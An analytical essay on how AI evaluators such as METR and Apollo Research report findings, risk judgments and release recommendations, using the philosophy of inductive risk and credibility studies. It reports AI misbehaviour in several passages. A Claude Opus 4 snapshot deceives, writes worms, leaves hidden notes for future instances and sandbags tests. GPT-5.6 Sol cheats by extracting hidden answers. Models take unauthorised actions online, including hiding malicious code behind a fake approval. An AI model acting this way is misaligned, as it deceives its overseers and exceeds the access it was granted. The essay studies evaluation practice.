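In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* itself (Anthropic, 2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR responded that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*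 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, but they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. If they are right about the reason, the judgment that risk is low will stop holding as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards get no worse.

In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged both the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models and whether they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to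 Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The verdict that the models may have crossed the threshold is consistent with the judgment that the risk was low, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a newspaper could write an alarming headline from the verdict or a reassuring one from the risk judgment, and both would be accurate.

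The overall conclusions of these reviews do not include advice to release, restrict or withdraw a model. METR examined the risk in depth, as well as how Anthropic should study and reduce it, but did not give such advice.

### Advice on methods: OpenAI's gpt-oss

An evaluator can also give a lot of advice while leaving the risk judgment to someone else. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the company cannot recall the copies. So before the release, OpenAI retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or cybersecurity.

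METR and other outside experts reviewed the method. They read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, and then met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI wanted suggestions about tests and elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities), and each had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR said it had not evaluated the merits of releasing the weights.

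METR made 17 recommendations, which reached both the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Seven concerned elicitation, six concerned additional tests, three were requests for information and one proposed a safeguard. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a fault in ProtocolQA could affect whether a later model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's robustness and to train the model on more similar material. OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data and reran all its models on a corrected version of the test, because an older version had overestimated performance.

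OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations and gave METR its reasons for declining the others. METR's table lists only eight as adopted, presumably because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

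It is easy to check whether a developer has acted on advice like this. METR recorded what OpenAI had done about each of its six most urgent requests. The adoption rate is weaker evidence of METR's influence than it looks, because OpenAI had limited the review in advance to changes it could make quickly. The missing criteria also limited METR to helping OpenAI measure the model better, because an outside evaluator cannot judge a model against a threshold it has never seen.

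### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

A few months before the gpt-oss review, Apollo Research gave Anthropic an explicit release recommendation. Anthropic had contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for its ability and willingness to commit sabotage, in case Anthropic's own assessments missed something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model quotes Apollo's conclusions at length.

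Apollo tested the snapshot in simulated situations where deception would help it reach a goal. In most of the tests, Apollo used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets at the start of a conversation, to tell the snapshot to pursue some goal "at any cost". The snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future instances of itself. It could also deliberately do badly on a test when it learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. But it was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier versions of Claude, and Apollo thought its attempts to undermine its developers would probably not have worked in practice.

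Apollo ended its summary with both a risk judgment and a release recommendation. It believed that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. But because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often in situations where this was useful, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

The recommendation does not follow from the risk judgment alone. If the snapshot could not cause a catastrophe, either some smaller harm was serious enough to keep it out of use, or Apollo believed that nobody should deploy a model that deceives this readily. Both reasons are defensible, but the quoted summary gives neither, so a reader could accept every finding and still not know which part of the advice to dispute.

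Anthropic replied that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It believed the main cause, though not the only one, was the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating this, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. Fixing the problem took several other changes to training besides restoring the data. Anthropic also noted that artificial features of the tests, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still called the increase over the previous model "highly concerning".

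Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without a retest by Apollo. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no results from the same evaluations on the final model. Based on its own tests, some with similar scenarios, it judged that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models.

Apollo had advised against deploying one version, and Anthropic sold a later one after working on the fault, so Anthropic did not simply override Apollo's advice. But only Anthropic provided evidence that the advice no longer applied. Apollo could have guarded against this by advising Anthropic not to deploy the model until a later version had passed the same tests. Anthropic would then have known what evidence might change Apollo's mind, and readers of the system card could have checked whether Anthropic had provided it.

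### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Apollo produced new evidence about Opus 4, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly weighed evidence that the company had produced. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, calls the first activity fact generation and the second evidence analysis, and finds it odd that people conflate them so often. For example, an evaluator generates a fact by trying to break into a developer's computers to test their security, and analyses evidence by combining that result with many others to judge the overall risk.

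Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to both run tests and judge risk. The skills seem very different to him, and he expects most of the facts that matter to a risk judgment to come from the developer. An analyst's judgment would then depend only indirectly on any single test, and the analyst would gain little from employing the people who ran it.

METR's experience partly supports the opposite view. METR lists 15 evaluation reports of its own between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. When it reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could compare the company's claims with its own measurements of the model's abilities. It accepted the May conclusion despite Anthropic's weak survey, partly because of its own later evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* deliberately combines the two kinds of work, using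 tests of internal models and private information from the companies to assess the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An analyst who runs no tests can still find a gap in an argument, but has less evidence to resolve it.

The distinction between fact generation and evidence analysis helps explain which conclusions an evaluator can support. Fact generation produces findings, from which a tester may learn exactly which safeguard to fix. Evaluators need evidence analysis to judge risk, and they need the most analysis to make a recommendation about the whole release.

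Evidence analysis often relies on facts that the evaluator cannot publish. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he means nothing sinister by it and would like a better name. The term applies when a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report does not state. For example, an evaluator who reports only that things look fine, based on private information, is evidence-laundering. Reporting a score that readers cannot verify doesn't count, because the evaluator has at least stated the fact.

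Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It has therefore started to give a METR team employee-like access, and it wants evaluators to publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Some reviews publish much more of their evidence than others. In the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic's redactions were small and METR judged them justified. Anthropic also summarised the most important missing details at METR's request. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies speed up their work. METR published a table of the important evidence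 that it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field is not ready for this arrangement. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has merely learned to game them. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when companies do not yet make standard claims that anyone could verify, and that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgments.

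This objection is strongest against risk judgments. If an evaluator uses secret data to report that Heron took over more than a quarter of the networks, readers at least know what it checked, but if it reports that the risk from Heron is low, they don't know which assumptions led to that conclusion. A release recommendation based on secret evidence requires even more trust, because readers can't see how much risk the evaluator weighed against the model's benefits.

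### Statements that are hard to classify

Calling a risk "unacceptable" goes beyond judging how likely and how severe the harm is. If the developer has published a limit, the statement can be a verdict that the risk exceeds it. Otherwise the evaluator has supplied the limit, and since nobody should take an unacceptable risk, the statement amounts to advice against releasing the model in its present form. An evaluator who means this should write it as a recommendation and give the reasons. Even "low" can reflect an unstated view about what is tolerable. Unless the terms are tied to fixed percentages, like those in Directive 203, a reader who hears that Anthropic's August rating went from "very low" to "low" learns that it rose but not by how much.

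The practical meaning of "we could not rule this out" depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 was capable enough of helping develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to require its ASL-3 protections, the stricter of the two sets it was considering. But it could not clearly rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. The responsible scaling officer and the chief executive made that determination. Doubt led to a specific action because Anthropic chose to treat it as a reason for more protection. In a report with no such rule, the phrase describes only the limits of the tests. It does not specify a probability, so Jurkovic and colleagues could, without contradiction, regard the risk as low and the evidence as inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

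Sometimes a test produces no measurement. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work autonomously on software tasks. An evaluator can report this failure as a finding if it describes what it tried, but the failure is not evidence that the ability is low. Advising the developer to design a better test would be a recommendation on methods, and advising it to delay release until there is a result would be a release recommendation.

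A similar difficulty arises when a developer withholds information. Shlegeris points out that if an evaluator makes its best guess about the gaps, a company that is doing surprisingly badly benefits from keeping quiet. But if the evaluator assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the rating as ignorant. The ratings project AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the project less credible. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by reporting the refusal to disclose as a finding and giving its risk estimate separately, with a wide range.

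Finally, a risk judgment can act as a release recommendation if it is published at launch. Readers who might take an evaluator's silence for approval are even more likely to read "we agree that the risk is low" as approval when it appears on the morning of a launch. An evaluator can make that mistake less likely by stating, as METR did for gpt-oss, that it has not evaluated the merits of the release.

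## Whether a finding can be free of value judgments

When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and declined to judge the merits of the release, it assumed that an evaluator can describe a danger without deciding how much danger is acceptable. Much of the case for reporting only findings depends on that assumption. Several philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that it is not quite right, although some simple arithmetic makes it look sound.

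### Where a risk threshold comes from

Suppose releasing a model is certain to bring a benefit B and also causes a loss L with probability p. The expected gain from release is B − pL, which is positive only when p is below B/L. That ratio is the risk threshold, and a decision-maker will not release the model if p is above it.

Suppose two decision-makers agree about every test result and accept that p is 0.5%. One thinks the loss would be 100 times as large as the benefit, which gives a threshold of 1%, and releases the model. The other thinks it would be 1,000 times as large, which gives a threshold of 0.1%, and holds the model back. The first expects to gain 0.5B from a release and the second expects to lose 4B. Part of their disagreement may be factual, such as how many people an attack would hurt. The rest is about how much those injuries matter compared with the good the model would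 do, and no test of the model can settle that.

An evaluator that reports p lets both decision-makers compare it with their own thresholds. An evaluator that writes only "do not release" has compared p with its own threshold but disclosed neither number, so the reader learns only that p is above that threshold. If the threshold is 0.1%, p could be 0.2%, which the first decision-maker would accept, or 20%, which neither would accept.

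Advice given without the underlying findings is still useful to a reader who knows roughly where the adviser stands. If an evaluator is known to tolerate more risk than the reader does, its "no" means that the risk is above the reader's threshold too. Similarly, "The Value of Biased Information" (1985), by the political scientist Randall Calvert, shows that a leader can sensibly prefer an adviser with a known bias, because advice that goes against the bias is especially informative. By the same logic, a "no" from an evaluator that objects to most releases gives a developer very little information.

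The formula uses a single value of p, but an evaluator usually thinks a range of values is possible. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that p is 0.1%, but sees a 5% chance that the tests missed something and p is really 10%. The most likely value is 0.1%, but the formula should use the average, which is about 0.6%. A decision-maker with a threshold of 0.5% would release the model based on the first number but not the second, so a report that gives only the evaluator's best guess can mislead even if the guess is good.

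The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. With the same spread of possibilities, a decision-maker whose threshold is 1% would release today for an expected gain of about 0.4B. If another month of testing would reveal which value of p is correct, the decision-maker could wait and release only in the good case, for an expected gain of about 0.86B before subtracting the loss from delay. Waiting is better unless the delay would lose more than 45% of the whole benefit. So an evaluator who knows that a month's work would settle the value of p should report that along with p, and can do so without recommending a decision.

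B and L also fall on different people. A developer collects much of the benefit of a release, while an attack using its model mostly harms others. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore set a higher threshold than the public would.

With these complications, the evaluator has more facts to supply, but the decision-maker still sets the threshold. A deeper objection is that an evaluator cannot estimate p without making value judgments.

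### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave the objection its best-known form in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk."

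Deciding whether to call a model safe involves arithmetic similar to deciding whether to release it. Suppose wrongly calling a model safe does harm F, and wrongly calling it unsafe does harm G. To minimise expected harm, an evaluator should call the model safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds F/(F + G). If the two mistakes are equally bad, that probability must exceed 50%. If the first is 99 times worse, it must exceed 99%. An evaluator who writes "safe" has therefore applied a threshold, much as one who writes "do not release" has.

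Richard Jeffrey replied in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities to them and let others decide what to do. A physician about to inoculate a child, for example, needs more confidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus than a veterinarian about to inoculate a monkey, so no single decision to accept that hypothesis could serve both. As in the case for separation, the scientist would report the probability, and the physician and the veterinarian would each decide whether to use the vaccine.

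Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who announces that p is 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that p is 0.5% and not some other number. This argument doesn't always hold, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But it does apply to an organisation that publishes estimates, which has to decide when a number is good enough to publish.

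Heather Douglas revived the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) by examining the judgments scientists make before they calculate a probability. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Over the years, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours, because some growths were borderline. Counting the borderline growths as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and needless regulation the likelier mistake, while leaving them out makes harm to the public likelier. These choices already affect the probability that Jeffrey's scientist reports, and someone who sees only the tumour totals cannot undo them.

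In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allowed values an "indirect" role, in which the consequences of an error affect how much evidence a scientist asks for. She ruled out a "direct" role when scientists weigh evidence, in which wanting a result to be true counts as a reason to believe it. The CIA economists who would not accept that arms were passing through Sihanoukville seem to have broken that rule. The rule is hard to enforce from outside because an evaluator who dislikes a result and one who worries about the consequences of a mistake will both ask for more evidence.

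Gregor Betz answered in "In Defence of the Value Free Ideal" (2013) that scientists can avoid the problem by hedging, which means replacing a plain claim with a weaker one, such as a range, a possibility or a statement that holds only under a stated assumption. If they weaken the claim enough, it becomes so secure that no reasonable view of how bad an error would be could change whether to accept it. For example, a pathologist could report ten clear tumours and six doubtful ones, and leave the regulator to decide how to count the six.

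This is a good description of what careful evaluators do, and probably the best answer to Douglas. But a report that leaves every choice open can be too long or too vague to use, and somebody still has to decide what to measure. Katie Steele's "The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments" (2012) adds that advisers often have to fit their beliefs to a fixed scale. An adviser whose belief falls between two categories must choose one, and can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

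The objection therefore shows that findings can contain value judgments, but it is a much weaker argument that evaluators might as well recommend decisions. The scoring rule behind a test result may reflect a small judgment about which error to avoid, and the evaluator can disclose the rule so that readers with different values can recalculate the result. To recommend whether to release a model, the evaluator must weigh all its benefits against all its harms, and readers who are given only the conclusion cannot redo that weighing with their own values.

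### No failures in 300 trials

Even a simple count can involve inductive risk. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 independent chances to do something dangerous, and it never does. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. At the conventional 95% confidence level, the evaluator can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

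The evaluator could write "we found no dangerous behaviour" or "we could not exclude a failure rate of 1%". Both statements are true of the same 300 trials, but a busy executive would probably take the first as good news and the second as a warning. There is decent evidence from medicine that such wording matters. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, describing the results to some as chances of survival and to others as chances of death. Physicians and patients alike chose surgery, which carried a higher immediate risk, less often when the figures were about death.

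An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by reporting the number of trials, the number of failures and the upper bound together, but some choices remain. The 95% confidence level is a convention about how often to tolerate being wrong. At 99%, the upper bound after 300 clean trials rises from about 1% to about 1.5%. Lowering the 95% bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials, so the decision to stop at 300 reflects a view of how much a rare failure matters. If users make a million such requests, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures.

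The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. The raw estimate is zero, and an evaluator who began by considering every rate equally likely would now expect about 0.33%. A decision-maker with a threshold of 0.5% could release the model on either of those figures and refuse on the bound. (This treats every failure as causing the loss L, which is a simplification.)

Whether the trials are independent matters more than any of these choices. If the 300 trials were 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 9.5%. If the model detects that it is being tested, the trials may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Both are factual weaknesses that an evaluator of any political outlook should report.

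### How METR scored a model that cheated

The counting was in doubt when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. eWEEK (2026) explained that this is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

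| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval around the standard estimate, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other figures because it covers only the statistical uncertainty under one scoring rule, not the choice of rule. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% confidence interval 5 to 40" would have had a properly calculated finding but would have underestimated METR's uncertainty.

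Evaluators can defend counting attempts in which a model cheated as failures, counting them as successes, or discarding them. Counting them as failures makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting them as successes can overstate its ability, since finding a leaked answer to a 50-hour task does not show that a model can do 50 hours of work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, although it sounds neutral. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a dangerous ability has a reason to take the higher figures seriously, and one who mainly fears a false alarm has a reason to prefer the lowest. Douglas's pathologists had the same problem with borderline growths.

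Values are only part of the difficulty, however. Nobody knows whether Sol could have finished those tasks honestly, and a better test could help find out. METR also noted that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. As evaluators fix such faults, the scoring rule should matter less.

METR published all three results and wrote that none was a robust measurement, which is roughly what Betz recommends. But it then made a risk judgment. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

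METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol had cheated and in OpenAI's reports of other incidents, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A reader who saw only the cheating rates would probably draw the opposite conclusion in both cases. METR's interpretation depends on a theory of how training and monitoring work, and hardly at all on values. So even an evaluator who makes no recommendation has a good reason to explain what the test results imply about risk.

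### Why Anthropic's rating went from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models in words instead of numbers. In February 2026 it rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April the rating for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was still "very low", even though Anthropic said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In its August report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

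The ratings cover catastrophic harm, such as a model tampering with safety research or with an organisation's decisions, not everyday misbehaviour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that, as far as he could tell, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low".

Sherman Kent had met the same problem at the CIA. In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", he recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

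Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In both sets of tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

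The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28, and that in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it appear that someone else had approved the change.

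Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution because it was less certain.

Anthropic's estimate of the risk may have risen because it became more uncertain, which involves no value judgment. In the earlier example, an evaluator was 95% sure that p was 0.1% and gave a 5% chance that it was 10%. If that 5% rises to 10%, the average p nearly doubles, from about 0.6% to 1.1%, even though the most likely value is still 0.1%. Alternatively, Anthropic may have kept the same estimate and changed the label because understating a catastrophic risk is worse than overstating it. That would be reasonable, and it would be an example of Rudner's argument in practice. Anthropic mentions both uncertainty, which fits the first explanation, and caution, which fits the second,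 and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

Mowshowitz thought that "very low" could never have been the right rating for the overall risk, because one of the report's eight supporting claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He was inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Jurkovic and colleagues also settled on "low", but they and Anthropic may not have had the same estimate in mind.

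Anthropic could have given a numerical range and stated how much the incidents had changed it. This would not obviously have been better, because nobody has a reliable way to put a percentage on this kind of risk, and an invented one might mislead readers more than a vague word does. A modest improvement would be to give two ratings, one for what the arguments support and one that includes the margin for caution.

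### The 1983 report on risk assessment

American regulators faced the same difficulty with chemicals. By the early 1980s, industry groups were complaining that agencies let their wish to regulate influence their science, and some wanted a separate central body to assess the risks. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known in the field as the Red Book.

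The report divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to and, from these, how large the risk is. In risk management, regulators weigh that result against economic, social and political concerns and choose what to do. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct, but it rejected the proposal to move assessment into a separate organisation because, like Kent, it worried that assessors too far from the regulators would produce work the regulators could not use.

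The Red Book acknowledged that assessment involves policy. It listed dozens of points at which the science does not settle the question and an assessor has to choose among plausible assumptions, such as whether benign tumours count as evidence of cancer risk, or whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats at high doses also does so in people at very low ones. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write guidelines for them in advance. Assessors would then follow a public rule instead of deciding each case knowing whom the answer would help.

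This is a sensible answer to Douglas, who published much later. It leaves the value judgments in place but moves them to a stage where more people can see and dispute them. METR's rule that cheating counts as failure is such a guideline, and the Sol evaluation shows how one can go wrong. This default was harmless when models seldom cheated, but it produced a dubious estimate once a model cheated often. METR responded by publishing the alternatives next to the default.

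Later committees of the same council thought agencies should connect estimating a risk more closely with deciding what to do about it. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that officials and affected people help decide which questions an assessment should address. *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed starting with the options for reducing a risk and designing the assessment to compare them. Both reports kept the two activities distinct, but they opposed having assessors work alone and produce estimates that nobody had requested.

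### The climate panel's rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up to review climate research, describes its reports as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its authors may analyse what a carbon tax would do but may not tell governments to adopt one. They also use a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Steele's objection about beliefs that fall between categories also applies to this scale.

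The rule has not kept politics out of the findings. Governments approve the summary for policymakers of each major report line by line, with the authors present to guard its accuracy. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures that showed greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by income, though the data remained in the underlying report. The figures contained only statistics and no advice, but some governments objected to the grouping, apparently because it might influence who would have to cut emissions under the next climate treaty.

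The rule works better when someone else has supplied the goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and they asked the IPCC to report on what that would involve. The IPCC answered in 2018 that, in scenarios that stay at or close to that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. These figures were conditional on the goal, though many newspapers treated them as instructions. The panel described what meeting the goal required, and governments remained free to decide that doing so was not worthwhile.

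An AI evaluator can write in the same form when a developer or a government has set a limit, for example by estimating which safeguards would bring a model's risk below it. No treaty sets such a limit for AI. An evaluator without a limit can still show what its estimate of p would imply under several thresholds, and let readers choose the threshold they accept.

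## Whether recommending costs an evaluator trust or access

An evaluator can have good grounds for a release recommendation and still be better off keeping it private. The usual argument is that a recommendation makes the evaluator look like an advocate, and that readers discount what advocates say, so they also give less weight to the report's findings. Sherman Kent argued much the same about intelligence analysts. Another worry is that developers will stop sharing their models with an evaluator whose advice they dislike.

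Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator then reports that it is. The reader isn't sure whether the evaluator is impartial or a campaigner. An impartial evaluator would report danger 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 10% when it is safe, while a campaigner would always report it. If the reader is 90% sure that the evaluator is impartial, the report should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 32%. If a recommendation has lowered that confidence to 50%, the same report should raise the estimate only to about 15%.

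So a reader can discount an advocate's findings without being hostile or unreasonable. But a reader who can check the finding, by reading the transcripts or repeating the test, doesn't have to guess at the evaluator's motives. A recommendation also reveals little to a reader who already knew the evaluator's opinions. And a clean result would be just as convincing as before, because the campaigner in this example never calls a model safe.

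The example assumes that a recommendation makes readers suspect a campaigner. Several experiments have tested whether it does.

### Experiments on scientists who give advice

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. Jacobs writes in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* that 1,235 Americans read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. Each person then read one of six Facebook posts under Wilson's name. The plainest post reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. The others described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of two policies, called for action in general terms, called for limits on power plant emissions, or called for more nuclear power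 plants.

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility. The post about limiting emissions also recommended a specific policy, so a recommendation was not enough by itself to lower credibility. Kotcher and colleagues suggested that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power, which just over half of Americans opposed at the time.

The experiment is better at ruling out a large loss of credibility than a small one. If the six groups were equal, each had about 200 people, giving the experiment only about an even chance of detecting a loss of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). One of Kotcher's co-authors pointed out other limits in an article for The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. None of the posts was openly partisan, and readers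 rated all of them as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not the post contained advice, which suggests that some distrust comes from the subject and that a scientist cannot avoid it by keeping quiet about policy.

Much of the same team then varied how controversial the advice was. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some people read only about the danger, while others read the same text plus a proposal for a law, either uncontroversial or controversial. For flu, the uncontroversial proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was to require all Americans to get a flu shot every year.

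Readers rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. Of the eight proposals, one lowered it and three raised it. The proposal for compulsory flu shots lowered it by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26. The controversial proposals on marijuana and climate change had no significant effect in a 2019 correction, which changed several coefficients but not the conclusions. The uncontroversial proposals raised Wilson's credibility on severe weather and climate change and had no significant effect on the other two subjects.

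Similar results appear outside the United States. Van Sebille and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave almost 1,000 Dutch people a text about making gardens greener, written in either a neutral or an advocating tone. Those who read the advocating text found the scientist more credible overall. Few people object to greener gardens, so this case is closer to the hand-washing signs than to the flu shots.

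In the experiment by Beall and colleagues, advice affected credibility partly by changing whether readers thought Wilson wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Beall and colleagues also describe earlier work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who led some people to expect climate scientists to inform them and others to expect persuasion. A persuasive message lowered trust among people who expected information but raised it among those who expected persuasion.

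### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

The strongest evidence that taking a side can damage trust comes from a study of the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president over Donald Trump in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and told half of them about the endorsement. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. The main analysis covered the 3,885 people who supported either candidate.

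Among Trump supporters, learning of the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed adviser by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. The first drop is roughly three times Dr Wilson's loss of trust over compulsory flu shots, although the two studies measured trust differently. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* as a well-informed adviser rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality did not change significantly.

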